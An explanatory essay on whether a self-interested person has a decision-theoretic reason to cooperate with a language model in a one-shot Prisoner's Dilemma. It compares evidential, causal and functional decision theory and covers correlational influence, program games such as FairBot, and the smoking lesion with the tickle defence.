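# Imitating human outputs versus sharing the human decision procedure

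## When one choice is evidence about another

A person and a large language model (a program that learned to write text from an enormous amount of human writing) play a game. Each can pay $1 to have the other receive $3. They cannot talk, each chooses without seeing the other's choice, and they will never interact again. Assume that each is trying to end up with as much money as possible. Should the person pay?

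A kind person might pay out of kindness. According to an argument in decision theory, the study of how to choose well, even someone who cares only about their own dollars may have a reason to pay, although they won't get the dollar back and paying won't change what the model does. Roughly, if the other player decides the way I do, then my paying is evidence that it will pay too, so I can expect to do better if I pay. People first made this argument about other people, and about imaginary twins and copies. It now has an odd new application to language models, because they often answer as people do, and writers on AI disagree about whether a person could strike a bargain with an AI on this basis.

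The phrase "decides the way I do" is a problem because how often two agents agree doesn't determine how much one's choice is evidence about the other's. Two agents can agree four times in five even when one's choice gives no information about the other's, and two agents that agree less often can have much more strongly related choices.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and superrationality

The $1-for-$3 game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on the puzzle at the RAND Corporation in 1950, usually get credit for it, and Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to make it easier to follow. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor makes the same offer to two bank robbers held in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the silent one serves a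 long sentence. If both confess, both are convicted but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on firearms charges. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual silence to mutual confession.

In the money game, paying takes the place of silence (game theorists call it cooperating) and refusing takes the place of confession (defecting).

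| | The model pays | The model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The person pays | $2 each | person −$1, model +$3 |
| The person refuses | person +$3, model −$1 | $0 each |

In either column, the person gets $1 more by refusing, so refusing "dominates" paying, and the same is true for the model. But if both players follow this reasoning they get nothing, when they could have had $2 each if both had paid. The cognitive scientist Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, preferred to describe this as a trade in which two strangers agree to leave bags for each other in a forest, and each is tempted to leave an empty one.

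A month later Hofstadter proposed a way out, which he named superrationality. Hofstadter (1985) reprinted the argument with later comments in *Metamagical Themas*. It assumes that all the players are perfectly rational, that they know this about each other, that they know that they know it, and so on. They all face the same situation, so if there is a correct answer, they will all reach it, just as two schoolchildren on opposite coasts who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. Therefore either everyone cooperates or everyone defects. Each player prefers everyone to cooperate, so each cooperates.

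Hofstadter was careful to deny that the players' choices affect one another. A schoolgirl who notices a mistake and changes her answer from 49 to 39 revises her belief about what the other children wrote, without changing their papers.

Most of the friends on whom Hofstadter tried the game defected anyway, and they have a reasonable defence. Even if all perfectly rational players reach the same answer, that answer might be "defect". A player who finds the dominance argument convincing can accept everything about the schoolchildren and conclude that the others, being equally rational, will defect too. To get from "we will all do the same" to "so I should cooperate", the player has to treat the common answer as still open, and choose between everyone cooperating and everyone defecting as if the outcome were up to them. Hofstadter admitted that the word "choose" fits badly here, and preferred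 to say that if reasoning guides one player to cooperate, it will guide them all. The rival decision theories disagree largely about whether a player may treat the answer as open in this way.

The column also treats as alike two comparisons that need to be distinguished once the other player is a machine. Besides the division sum, Hofstadter imagined two counties, Belknap in New Hampshire and Modoc in California, whose results had been very similar over many national elections. Nobody would suspect one county of influencing the other. Similar electorates under similar pressures vote alike, and Hofstadter thought this no more mysterious than the children's agreement about 507 and 13. Neither is mysterious, but they are different sorts of agreement. A local scandal could have changed Modoc County's vote without affecting Belknap County's, whereas the Modoc County schoolboy must get 39 if he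 does the division correctly.

### Three rules for choosing

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. In the money game, an evidential reasoner compares how likely the other player is to have paid given the news "I paid" and given the news "I refused". If paying is strong enough evidence that the other player pays too, the news of having paid is worth more than the dollar. The reasoner does not need to know why the two choices are linked.

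Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that one should choose the act with the best physical effects. Its defenders grant that an act can be evidence but deny that this is a reason to perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias, where heads on the first toss is evidence that the second will come up heads but does not cause it. Similarly, cooperating with someone who thinks exactly as you do is, in the entry's words, "auspicious but not efficacious". In the money game, let q be the probability that the other player pays. Nothing the person does can change q, so paying is worth 3q − 1 dollars and refusing is worth 3q, which is a dollar better whatever q is. The philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, held that it is rational to defect no matter how alike the two players are,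 and no matter how certain they are that they will decide alike.

Functional decision theory (FDT), which comes from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), relies on the difference between a decision procedure and a decision function. A decision procedure is the steps by which an agent gets from its beliefs and goals to a choice. A decision function is the mapping from situations to choices that the procedure computes. Different procedures can compute the same function, as when long division and repeated subtraction both give 39 for 507 divided by 13. FDT is the rule that one should choose as if setting the output of one's decision function, wherever in the world something computes that function. A functional reasoner therefore considers what would happen if the function gave the other answer here, both for itself and for any other player who computes it. Like a causal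 reasoner, it is indifferent to mere signs, but it will still cooperate with a player in a sealed room, provided that player computes the same function.

Nobody has settled which rule is right. Philosophers have done a good deal of formal work on the Prisoner's Dilemma between near-copies, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still reports supporters of each side. When facing a language model, an evidential reasoner and a functional reasoner will want to know different things about the model, while a causal reasoner can keep the dollar without knowing anything about it.

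### How a model comes to write like a person

Models start to resemble people in pretraining, the first stage of their training. Developers train the model to imitate people by adjusting it so that its outputs match recorded human outputs. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, which tries to explain why the company's AI assistants seem so human, describes the task as predicting what comes next given the opening of a document, such as a news article, a piece of code or a forum conversation.

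The training program gives the model the beginning of a text that somebody wrote, for instance "I kept my dollar because I didn't trust the". The model computes a probability for every word that could come next (strictly, for every token, which is a word or a piece of one). The lower the probability it gave to the word the writer actually used, the larger the error. The program then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which there are typically billions, in a direction that would have made that word a little more probable. It repeats this process for the next word and the next text, an enormous number of times.

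The error depends only on the words. Whoever kept the dollar may have weighed the stakes, followed a rule they were taught, or tossed a coin, and the training program has access to this only through what the person wrote. The training objective alone does not determine whether a model that predicts such sentences well computes something close to what the writers computed or something quite different that yields similar words.

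Current models are no longer pure imitators. After pretraining a model, developers train it further with reinforcement learning, in which they score its outputs and adjust it to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* describes the best-known variety, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick the better of two outputs, and developers use many such picks to train a separate "reward model" that predicts which outputs people will prefer. They then tune the original model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes uses of this further training that the leading laboratories now consider essential, above all giving a model its personality.

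So whether a model pays the dollar may depend as much on the kind of assistant its company wanted as on the people whose writing it learned from. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) provides some evidence of this. It reports that cooperation differs up to 48-fold between models, and that the company behind a model explains more of the variation than the model's size or generation does. Human influence may still survive indirectly. *The persona selection model*, by researchers at Anthropic, describes a language model as an actor or author able to simulate a vast range of characters, including the assistant. If this is right, any connection between a person's choice and the model's would have to come through how that character decides. The paper leaves open how far models will remain like characters as developers scale up reinforcement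 learning.

### Putting a number on the tie

Suppose people and models have played the money game many times and mostly made the same choice. Anyone with the records can calculate the match rate, which is how often two agents make the same choice in the same situation. But very different explanations are compatible with the same match rate.

One kind is a common-cause correlation, in which some earlier factor shaped both choices. Perhaps the person grew up on stories in which generous strangers prosper, and the same stories were in the model's training text. The person's paying is then some evidence that the stories encourage generosity, which is in turn some evidence that the model will pay. But if a sudden bad mood makes the person keep the dollar, the model's choice doesn't change.

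Logical dependence, which Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence, is a tighter relation. The same function determines both outputs, so if we suppose it gave a different result, we must suppose that both outputs were different. The two children dividing 507 by 13 are an example. Two agents can also agree without either relation, when they have strong habits that happen to lead to the same choice.

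What an evidential reasoner needs is a number that the match rate does not supply:

c = (probability that the other pays if I pay) − (probability that the other pays if I refuse), given all I know.

Finnveden calls this quantity correlational influence in *Asymmetric ECL*, an essay on cooperation between agents who can never meet. If c is 0, my choice is no evidence about the other player's, and if c is 1, the other player is certain to do as I do. The word "influence" is slightly misleading, since neither player has to causally affect the other. The value of c depends on what a player believes, so Finnveden uses separate numbers for Alice's view of Bob and Bob's view of Alice, and these can differ.

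If the other player pays with probability p₁ when I pay and p₀ when I refuse, then paying is worth 3p₁ − 1 dollars on average and refusing is worth 3p₀. The difference is 3(p₁ − p₀) − 1, or 3c − 1, so paying is better on average exactly when c exceeds 1/3. In any game of this form, the threshold is the cost of helping divided by the benefit to the recipient.

The result is this simple partly because a payment from the other player is worth $3 to me whatever I do, which isn't true in many Prisoner's Dilemmas. In the one Hofstadter used, mutual cooperation brings $3 each and mutual defection $1 each, while a lone defector gets $5 and the lone cooperator nothing. Cooperating then has the higher expected payoff when 3p₁ is greater than 4p₀ + 1. If p₁ is 1 and p₀ is 0.5, the two choices have equal expected payoffs, but if p₁ is 0.5 and p₀ is 0, cooperating is worth 50 cents more, although c is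 0.5 in both cases.

Lewis had reached the same sort of threshold decades earlier by treating the other prisoner as a replica of oneself, possibly a poor one. Lewis thought a pattern of bits in a computer would serve as a replica too, as would beads on an abacus. The replica's reliability is the average of my probability that it cooperates if I do and my probability that it defects if I do. Evidential reasoning favours cooperating when this average is above (1 + r)/2, where r is the cost divided by the benefit. The average equals (1 + c)/2, so the condition is again c > r. For Lewis's stakes, a thousand dollars against a million, the replica needs to be only 50.05% reliable. For $1 against $3, it needs to be about 67% reliable. Lewis also pointed out that players may be alike because they are prone to the same sorts of irrationality, so a model that had picked up human foibles along with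 human arguments could still count as a replica.

Two examples show how much c and the match rate can differ. In the first, both agents pay 90% of the time, each independently of the other, and both know it. They both pay in 81% of cases and both refuse in 1%, for a match rate of 82%. But the other player's chance of paying is 90% whether I pay or refuse, so c is 0. I can expect $1.70 if I pay and $2.70 if I refuse, so paying leaves me $1 worse off on average. I'm lucky to have such a generous partner, but that gives me no selfish reason to pay.

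In the second example, the other agent has a probability of one half of computing the same function as I do, in which case its output must equal mine. Otherwise it flips a fair coin. I cannot tell which case holds, and my own choice gives no clue. The match rate is 75%, because we always match in the first case and match half the time in the second. The other agent therefore pays with probability 0.75 if I pay and 0.25 if I refuse, so c is 0.5. Paying brings me $1.25 on average and refusing brings $0.75, so paying is worth $0.50 more, the same figure that Finnveden gets for this game with a c of 50 percentage points.

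The pair that agrees less often has the stronger tie. Lewis's average helps explain why we misjudged the first pair. Those agents agree 90% of the time when I pay but only 10% of the time when I refuse, so the average is 50%, no better than chance. The 10% barely affects the match rate because refusals are so rare.

If both agents pay at the same overall rate p, their match rate equals 1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − c). An 82% match rate therefore gives a c of 0 if the agents pay nine times in ten, but 0.64 if they pay half the time. We learn little from how often a model agrees with people unless we also know how lopsided the answers were.

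A c of 0.64 can arise even when the players compute no common function. Suppose that in half of all towns each resident, human or machine, independently pays 90% of the time, and in the other half each pays 10% of the time. The match rate is 82% in every town. A player who thinks of themselves as a typical resident, but doesn't know which kind of town this is, should treat their own paying as evidence that the town is generous. For that player p₁ is 0.82 and p₀ is 0.18, so c is 0.64 and paying is worth +$0.92. If the player learns which kind of town it is, c drops to 0, because c is calculated "given all I know". Similarly, one toss of a coin of unknown bias is evidence about the next only until you learn the bias. An evidential reasoner would pay before learning the town and refuse afterwards. A functional reasoner would refuse both times, because no other resident's choice depends on the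 function that reasoner is computing, but would pay in the example with the coin-flipping partner, where c is only 0.5.

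## Two calculators and two identical prisoners: computing the same function

A functional reasoner facing another player wants to know whether they both compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares use calculators to explain what this means.

Two calculators sit on opposite sides of the globe, and someone types 6288 + 1048 into each. They may differ in design, but if both work, both display 7336, so anyone who sees one display can be fairly sure of the other. Any two calculators on Earth owe their existence to many of the same events. To rule out this shared history as the explanation, Yudkowsky and Soares move the second calculator to the other side of the universe, where aliens discovered arithmetic for themselves. The displays still match because both machines compute the same function and the sum has only one answer. In other words, both displays subjunctively depend on that function.

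A scribe in Paris who watches the first calculator can write down whatever it shows without knowing how to add. The note depends causally on the display. It also depends on the sum, since a different sum would have led to a different display and so to a different note. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence.

Lastly, the Paris calculator is pink and so, by coincidence, is one in Tokyo. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the Tokyo one would still be pink. The same would be true if one factory had moulded both from a single batch of plastic. One calculator's colour would then be evidence of the other's, but repainting the first would leave the second as it was. (The smoking lesion, the subject of the next section, has this structure.)

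Suppose that the distant calculator, the one that is also doing the sum, is the pink one in Tokyo. Two suppositions then separate the three relations:

| | If a cosmic ray altered the Paris display | If 6288 + 1048 had a different sum |
|---|---|---|
| The scribe's note | changes | changes |
| The Tokyo calculator's answer | stays the same | changes |
| The Tokyo calculator's colour | stays the same | stays the same |

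A causal reasoner treats a choice as changing what one calculator displays, while a functional reasoner treats it as changing the sum that both calculators compute.

### The psychological twin

Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and her perfect psychological twin. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. The two sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate, but they know that they reason in the same way, from the same considerations. Lewis used the same stakes, and with them even a very weak correlation between the two choices is enough for an evidential reasoner to cooperate.

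A causal reasoner defects, since this wins her an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. Her twin reasons identically, and both leave with $1,000.

A functional reasoner notes that her twin is following the same reasoning she is now following, and asks what its conclusion should be. If the conclusion is to cooperate, both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If it is to defect, both defect and she gets $1,000. So she decides to cooperate. Hofstadter's superrational player also had to treat the shared answer as still open, but without a clear account of why that was allowed. Here the answer is open in the sense that the reasoning that produces it in both rooms has not finished.

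The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal, was not persuaded and later published the objections. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz calls the theory's recommendation in this sort of case "insane", but admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. Schwarz would rather get cooperation by changing what the agents want. If each twin cares about the other's prison sentence as much as her own, staying silent is the better choice whatever the other does. Two such agents would cooperate reliably even if their choices were independent.

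### Supposing that a sum comes out differently

If the agent's function outputs "cooperate" in this situation, that output is logically necessary, just as 6288 + 1048 must equal 7336. One of the two outcomes she compares is therefore impossible, and philosophers call the supposition that it occurs a counterpossible. A causal reasoner only has to suppose that she acted differently, which seems a much more ordinary supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of reasoning from impossible suppositions, and they call this the "main drawback" of their theory relative to CDT.

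In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. A mathematician who assumes that there is a largest prime number soon derives a contradiction, and stops there. Schwarz says that if the agent may reason in the same way from "my function outputs *defect*", she can conclude that her twin defects, that her twin cooperates, and that there are round squares. Her probabilities will also be incoherent, because she is meant to be certain of her supposition while presumably remaining certain of elementary arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false.

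In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) tries to imagine the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Because the laws of nature rely on mathematics, this world has no atoms or electrons and nothing of value, so it is clearly not the world the agent was meant to consider.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason without trouble about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is presumably a contradiction. An agent also needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a prediction of her action would differ if her function had a different output, and can do this without a general theory of the impossible. They also consider having the agent ask "what if I used a different function?" instead, but this doesn't avoid the problem, because she must still imagine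 everyone who predicts her actual function behaving as if it had given the replacement's answer.

Schwarz wonders why the agent can't simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who defects here", which is false but possible. Kocurek develops this suggestion in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. The number 7336 could not have been a different number, but the phrase "the number on this screen" could have picked out a different number. In the same way, "the function I use" could have picked out a different function. Only an agent who is certain which function it uses, and holds that certainty fixed, has to suppose something impossible. Few people are in that position, but an AI that can read its own source code might be.

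This repair removes the link between the two distant calculators, which depended on the impossible supposition. If the Paris calculator had been a different kind of machine, one that displays 7337 for this sum, the scribe's note would be different, but the aliens' calculator would still show 7336. Likewise, if I suppose that I am the kind of person who refuses to pay, whether the other player also refuses depends on how we came to be alike. If somebody built it as a copy of me, it would refuse too, but if we arrived at the same rule separately, the supposition changes only me.

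In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris_Leong (2019) proposes preserving the link between processes by replacing their function in all of them at once with a similar one that gives the other output. But this requires already knowing which processes are linked, and Chris_Leong doesn't specify what makes the new function similar enough.

### Copies that are not quite exact

Real players are never perfectly identical. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if a predictor's model of an agent is imperfect, or the agent is partly random, the dependence is "weakened, but not eliminated". Someone who reads 7336 off one calculator can still reasonably infer what the other shows, even though they might have hallucinated the number or a cosmic ray might have struck the circuitry, because the outputs have to agree unless one of the machines makes an error.

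This sort of weakening is easy to quantify. A calculator that fails at random one time in a hundred computes the sum the other 99 times, and the coin-flipping partner in the money game was a similar case with a much higher failure rate. A machine that works perfectly but computes something slightly different is harder to assess. For example, a calculator that never carries correctly gives 46 for 12 + 34, but gives 7226 for 6288 + 1048 instead of 7336. Even complete knowledge of both functions doesn't tell us what it would show if the true sum were 7346, because that depends on how we imagine the sum changing. Its answer might change too if we imagine that the digits add up differently, but it would stay at 7226 if we imagine that only the carrying works differently.

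Most interesting pairs of agents are like this. The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, gives the examples of a brother, an almost exact copy, and two successive versions of Anthropic's model Claude. A functional reasoner needs a measure of how similar two algorithms are to judge whether one's output would differ if the other's did. The measure should ignore irrelevant likenesses, such as making similar jokes. It also can't be the correlation between the two agents' choices, because that would make FDT a variety of EDT. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that any such measure exists, and nobody has produced one that both sides accept.

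*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), a reply to the critics, instead uses p, the probability that the other player's choice corresponds to mine. In the money game, if the other player would otherwise refuse, paying beats refusing when p is above 1/3, the same threshold as for c. This is workable advice, but p measures my confidence that the correspondence holds, not how closely two agents correspond when I already know that they differ a little.

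### Which function does a calculator compute?

MacAskill has a more basic objection, which applies even to perfect copies. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If the foreigners use the sign as we do, their calculator computes the sum and then outputs its negative, so the two run different algorithms. If the sign marks a positive number in their country, the algorithms are the same and only the notation differs. According to MacAskill, there are just two physical processes, and the rest is interpretation. If so, no fact settles whether another player computes my function, and so none settles what a functional reasoner should do.

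Some accounts of computation do give an answer, but most of them imply that a physical system runs very many algorithms at once. MacAskill points out that some process in the US economy might happen to have the same structure as a functional reasoner's decision function. The reasoner would then have to suppose that the economy changes with their choice.

Some defenders of FDT on the forum LessWrong answer that the foreign calculator has to compute the ordinary sum before adding its sign, so both calculators depend on the same addition. Others there point out that the argument also works in reverse, since one could just as well describe our calculator as computing the foreign answer and then dropping the sign.

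*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* gives a better reply. The two calculators correspond exactly once we relabel the outputs, and a decision-maker who knows this doesn't need a further fact about which algorithm is "really" running. The correspondence matters if the agent can find it, check it and benefit from it. Nobody has proposed a correspondence like this between a brain and the US economy.

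In the money game, the labels cause little trouble, because a dollar either changes hands or it doesn't. But dependence between players supports cooperation only when their actions also match. A player might compute my function and then do the opposite. Up to relabelling, we compute the same thing, and the dependence between us is complete. Yet this player refuses if I pay and pays if I refuse, so I should refuse and collect $3.

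A reader replying to Bentham's Bulldog on LessWrong proposes counting two programs as the same if knowing one's output helps you work out the other's. The reader imagines twins written in two programming languages that are identical except that capital and small letters are swapped. One twin is in a red room and the other is in a blue room. Suppose my program cooperates in the red room. Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout the record of its computation gives another valid computation, so my program would cooperate in the blue room too. Translating it into the other language doesn't change what it does, so my twin cooperates. This conclusion follows from the structure of the programs, without statistics about how often twins agree. Nobody can yet make such a deduction for a person and a language model, because nobody can write down the two programs.

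Other LessWrong contributors have tried to replace the definition of subjunctive dependence. They mostly discuss Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects you to leave a visible $1,000 behind. MacAskill had objected that a predictor could do well without running anything like your algorithm. It could go by nationality, for instance, if Scots tend to leave the $1,000 and the English tend to take it. Under one rival definition, a prediction depends on an agent to the extent that it uses correlations that would hold whatever source code the agent was given. Predictions based on nationality or eye colour don't meet this definition, because a programmer could make a brown-eyed agent take or leave the $1,000. Predictions based on how the same code behaved in the past may meet it.

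Defenders of the original definition answer that it already covers this last case. If the predictor relies on your choices in 100 earlier games, its prediction depends on your function, because your function produced those choices.

The two definitions give different answers for agents with separate histories. Rewriting the Paris calculator's code would not change the aliens' calculator, so if we extend the rival definition from predictions to outputs in general, the two calculators don't depend on each other. A third proposal doesn't use functions and instead counts two outputs as dependent if, given the same inputs, they vary together across possible worlds. This easily handles the minus signs. But neighbours in a town of unknown generosity would also count as dependent, unless the kind of town is among the inputs, and FDT was supposed to exclude that sort of correlation.

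### How finely to describe a decision

Suppose a person pays whenever the other player would gain at least twice what paying costs, and a model pays whenever the request is polite. Someone politely asks each of them to give up $1 so that the other player gets $3, and both pay. If we describe only this situation and the outputs "pay" and "refuse", the two compute the same function. But so do any two players who happen to make the same choice, so dependence would mean only that outputs match. If we include more situations, the functions differ. For example, if the benefit is $1.50 and the request is still polite, only the model pays. If we describe each decision finely enough to include its reasons, wording and timing, no two people compute the same function, and perhaps nobody computes the same one at two different times.

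So a functional reasoner who describes the decision coarsely will pay, while one who describes it finely will refuse, even if they agree about every physical fact. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* recommends a description in between. Two negotiators from the same culture may correspond only in how they respond to a very low offer, but that is enough if they face one. To check a supposed correspondence, one should give both parties widely varied inputs and try hard to make them diverge. Varying the benefit or the politeness of the request would quickly make the two players above diverge. Someone still has to decide which situations to include in the test.

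MacAskill objects that the recommendation must also change at some arbitrary point. We could turn a simple physical process into a full predictor in tiny steps, and at one of those steps a functional reasoner would have to switch from ignoring it to cooperating with it. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts this jump and places it where a correspondence first becomes good enough to use.

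Bentham's Bulldog describes an odder case. I play a Prisoner's Dilemma against someone who has been psychologically identical to me up to that moment, and who then defects. If I would cooperate, we evidently don't compute the same function, so I should defect. But if I would defect, we seem to compute the same function, so I should cooperate. I was hoping to base my choice on whether we compute the same function, but that appears to depend on what I choose.

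### Programs that read each other

Computer scientists can avoid many of these puzzles by using program games, in which Alice and Bob each submit a program that reads the other program's source code and then cooperates or defects.

The simplest cooperative program is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's source code matches its own character for character and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate with each other, and no program can exploit them. But Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that CliqueBot will defect against a program that does exactly the same thing with different formatting. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, consider this too fragile to be much use in practice, since AI systems built for different owners will usually have different code.

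*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it. FairBot looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also be used to state facts about programs. As long as the axioms prove only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. When two FairBots play each other, each one's cooperation depends on a proof that the other cooperates, so mutual defection seems just as consistent as mutual cooperation.

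Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. The proof uses Löb's theorem. For any statement S, if the axioms prove "if S is provable, then S is true", they also prove S. Let S be "both FairBots cooperate". If S were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates and would therefore cooperate, making S true. The axioms can prove this conditional from how the programs work, so by Löb's theorem they also prove S. Both programs find that proof and cooperate.

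This assumes an unlimited search. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, showed that FairBots that search only for proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. In September 2026, Levine listed how high the limit has to be as an open problem in the field.

FairBots cooperate across programming languages and across some differences in their axioms. Barasz and colleagues also describe PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove, from slightly stronger axioms, that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against a program that always cooperates, while FairBot cooperates with it. Since the two give different outputs in the same situation, they don't compute the same decision function on any reasonable description. They still cooperate with each other,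 and each can prove that the other will.

Programs can also reach cooperation through simulation instead of proof. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a program that cooperates outright 1% of the time and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. When two of these programs play each other, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until a simulated copy cooperates outright, on average about a hundred levels down. Every program above it then makes the same choice.

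None of this requires Alice and Bob to accept EDT or FDT. If Alice submits a program that always defects, Bob's FairBot reads it and defects. Her submission physically affects what Bob's program does, so even a causal reasoner has a reason to submit a FairBot. But a FairBot needs to read the other player's entire program. Levine notes that people show one another their intentions only partially, through cues like tone of voice and facial expression. A person playing the money game with a language model has no source code to submit.

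## The smoking lesion: correlation through a common cause

A person with no source code to submit may still notice that people and language models tend to make similar choices. Often this is because something earlier shaped both, just as two calculators can both be pink because they were made from the same batch of plastic. Philosophers often test their theories of this kind of similarity on a story about smoking that Brian Skyrms published in 1980.

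In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, smoking is harmless. Some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. An agent can't tell whether she has the lesion and can't do anything about it. She values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding the cancer at $1,000,000, and she must decide whether to smoke.

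An evidential reasoner refrains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. The story doesn't say what share of smokers have it, but the exact figure hardly matters. Suppose 80% of smokers and 20% of abstainers have the lesion. A smoker then avoids cancer 20.6% of the time and an abstainer 79.4% of the time, so the expected value of smoking is $207,000 and that of refraining is $794,000. Refraining would still have the higher expected value if the lesion were only 0.11 percentage points more common among smokers than among abstainers.

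A causal reasoner smokes because smoking gains her the $1,000 and doesn't affect whether she has the arterial lesion. A functional reasoner also smokes. The cancer doesn't compute her decision function or contain a model of it, so her estimated chance of cancer stays the same when she imagines the function giving a different answer.

The same functional reasoner leaves the visible $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has filled the closed box only if it expected her to leave the $1,000. This looks inconsistent, because in both problems something she can no longer affect has determined whether she gets the million, and she then decides whether to take a sure $1,000. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent must treat the two problems alike. Causal theorists have used the comparison to defend taking both boxes. They argue that refraining from smoking is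 plainly silly, so leaving the $1,000 must be too.

### Two contracts

In Yudkowsky's test for distinguishing Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion, a causal reasoner is offered two contracts. One binds her to take only the closed box and takes effect before the predictor predicts her choice. The other binds her not to smoke and takes effect before the cancer spreads.

She would gladly sign the Newcomb contract. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, someone bound to take one box can expect $990,000 and someone who is going to take both can expect $11,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to sign. The smoking contract would deprive her of a pleasure worth $1,000 without benefiting her lungs. So even by the standards of CDT, the predictor differs from the lesion in an important way, because the predictor is going to examine her and a contract can change what it finds.

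But the test only detects causes. Suppose my psychological twin is already sitting in a sealed room. A contract that binds me to cooperate doesn't affect the twin, so a causal reasoner in my place would turn it down for the same reason she turned down the smoking contract. If somebody were going to make the twin tomorrow by copying me, commitments included, she would sign today. FDT recommends cooperating in both cases. So a failed test doesn't show that two choices are correlated only through a common cause. In the money game, a language model that has finished training is like the twin who already exists, because no promise I make now can affect it.

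Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to results. They expect the agent who does best over many rounds of both problems to be one who takes one box and smokes, and they suggest we would all be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* answers that if the daughter might have a gene that causes cancer, a parent should hope she follows EDT. News that she was going to refrain from smoking would be good news about her genes, even though the hope sounds perverse. Abstainers would also survive at a higher rate than smokers overall. Smoking comes out ahead only if one compares smokers with abstainers who have the same lesion status, and the two sides disagree about whether that is the right comparison.

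### The tickle defence

Many defenders of EDT deny that it implies anyone should refrain from smoking. They argue that the lesion presumably causes smoking by giving people a craving, and that people can usually tell when they have a craving.

Suppose half of all people have the lesion, and that 90% of them feel the craving, compared with 10% of people without the lesion. A woman who notices the craving should then think it 90% likely that she has the lesion. Suppose also that people with the craving smoke equally often whether or not they have the lesion. Then 90% of people with the craving have the lesion, whether they smoke or not. Once she has noticed the craving, smoking gives her no further evidence that she has the lesion, so according to EDT she should smoke if she enjoys it.

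Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the imagined sensation that gives the cause away. In symbols, let L be the lesion, T the tickle and S the act of smoking. The tickle "screens off" the act from the lesion when

P(L | T and S) = P(L | T),

that is, when someone who already knows about the tickle learns nothing more about the lesion from the act.

Most decisions don't come with a craving, but Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a rational agent can do without one. As Huttegger explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023), Eells assumes that a common cause can lead a rational person to act only by giving them beliefs and desires that make the act look best. If so, people who know their own beliefs and desires already have any information about the cause that their act could give them. Eells called this self-knowledge a metatickle.

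The argument also applies to Newcomb's problem. If the agent's beliefs and desires produced both her choice and the prediction, and she knows what they are, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the closed box, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. Eells welcomed this result because he wanted to get CDT's advice without having to talk about causes. It is less welcome to anyone who hoped EDT would support cooperation between similar players.

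Arif Ahmed defends EDT in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). According to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary by Schwarz, Ahmed accepts the tickle defence for the medical stories and thinks that the only realistic Newcomb problems are certain Prisoner's Dilemmas. This is because two prisoners can be alike in how they reason as well as in what they want. I can know all my beliefs and desires before I start thinking and still not know what I will conclude. My conclusion may then give me new evidence about the conclusion of someone who thinks as I do.

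### Agents who don't know what they want

The tickle defence assumes that agents know themselves well, and critics have mostly attacked that assumption. Lewis objected that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires, or don't act on them, and that a theory of rational choice should advise them too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Horwich added that an agent could know her beliefs and desires and still be unsure how they lead to her choice.

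Ahmed has replied that nobody can apply decision theory without knowing what they want. Schwarz thinks this is confused, because EDT only requires people to choose the act that is best given their actual beliefs and desires, and they could do this reliably while knowing little about either. According to many popular theories in psychology, unknown desires drive much of what we do.

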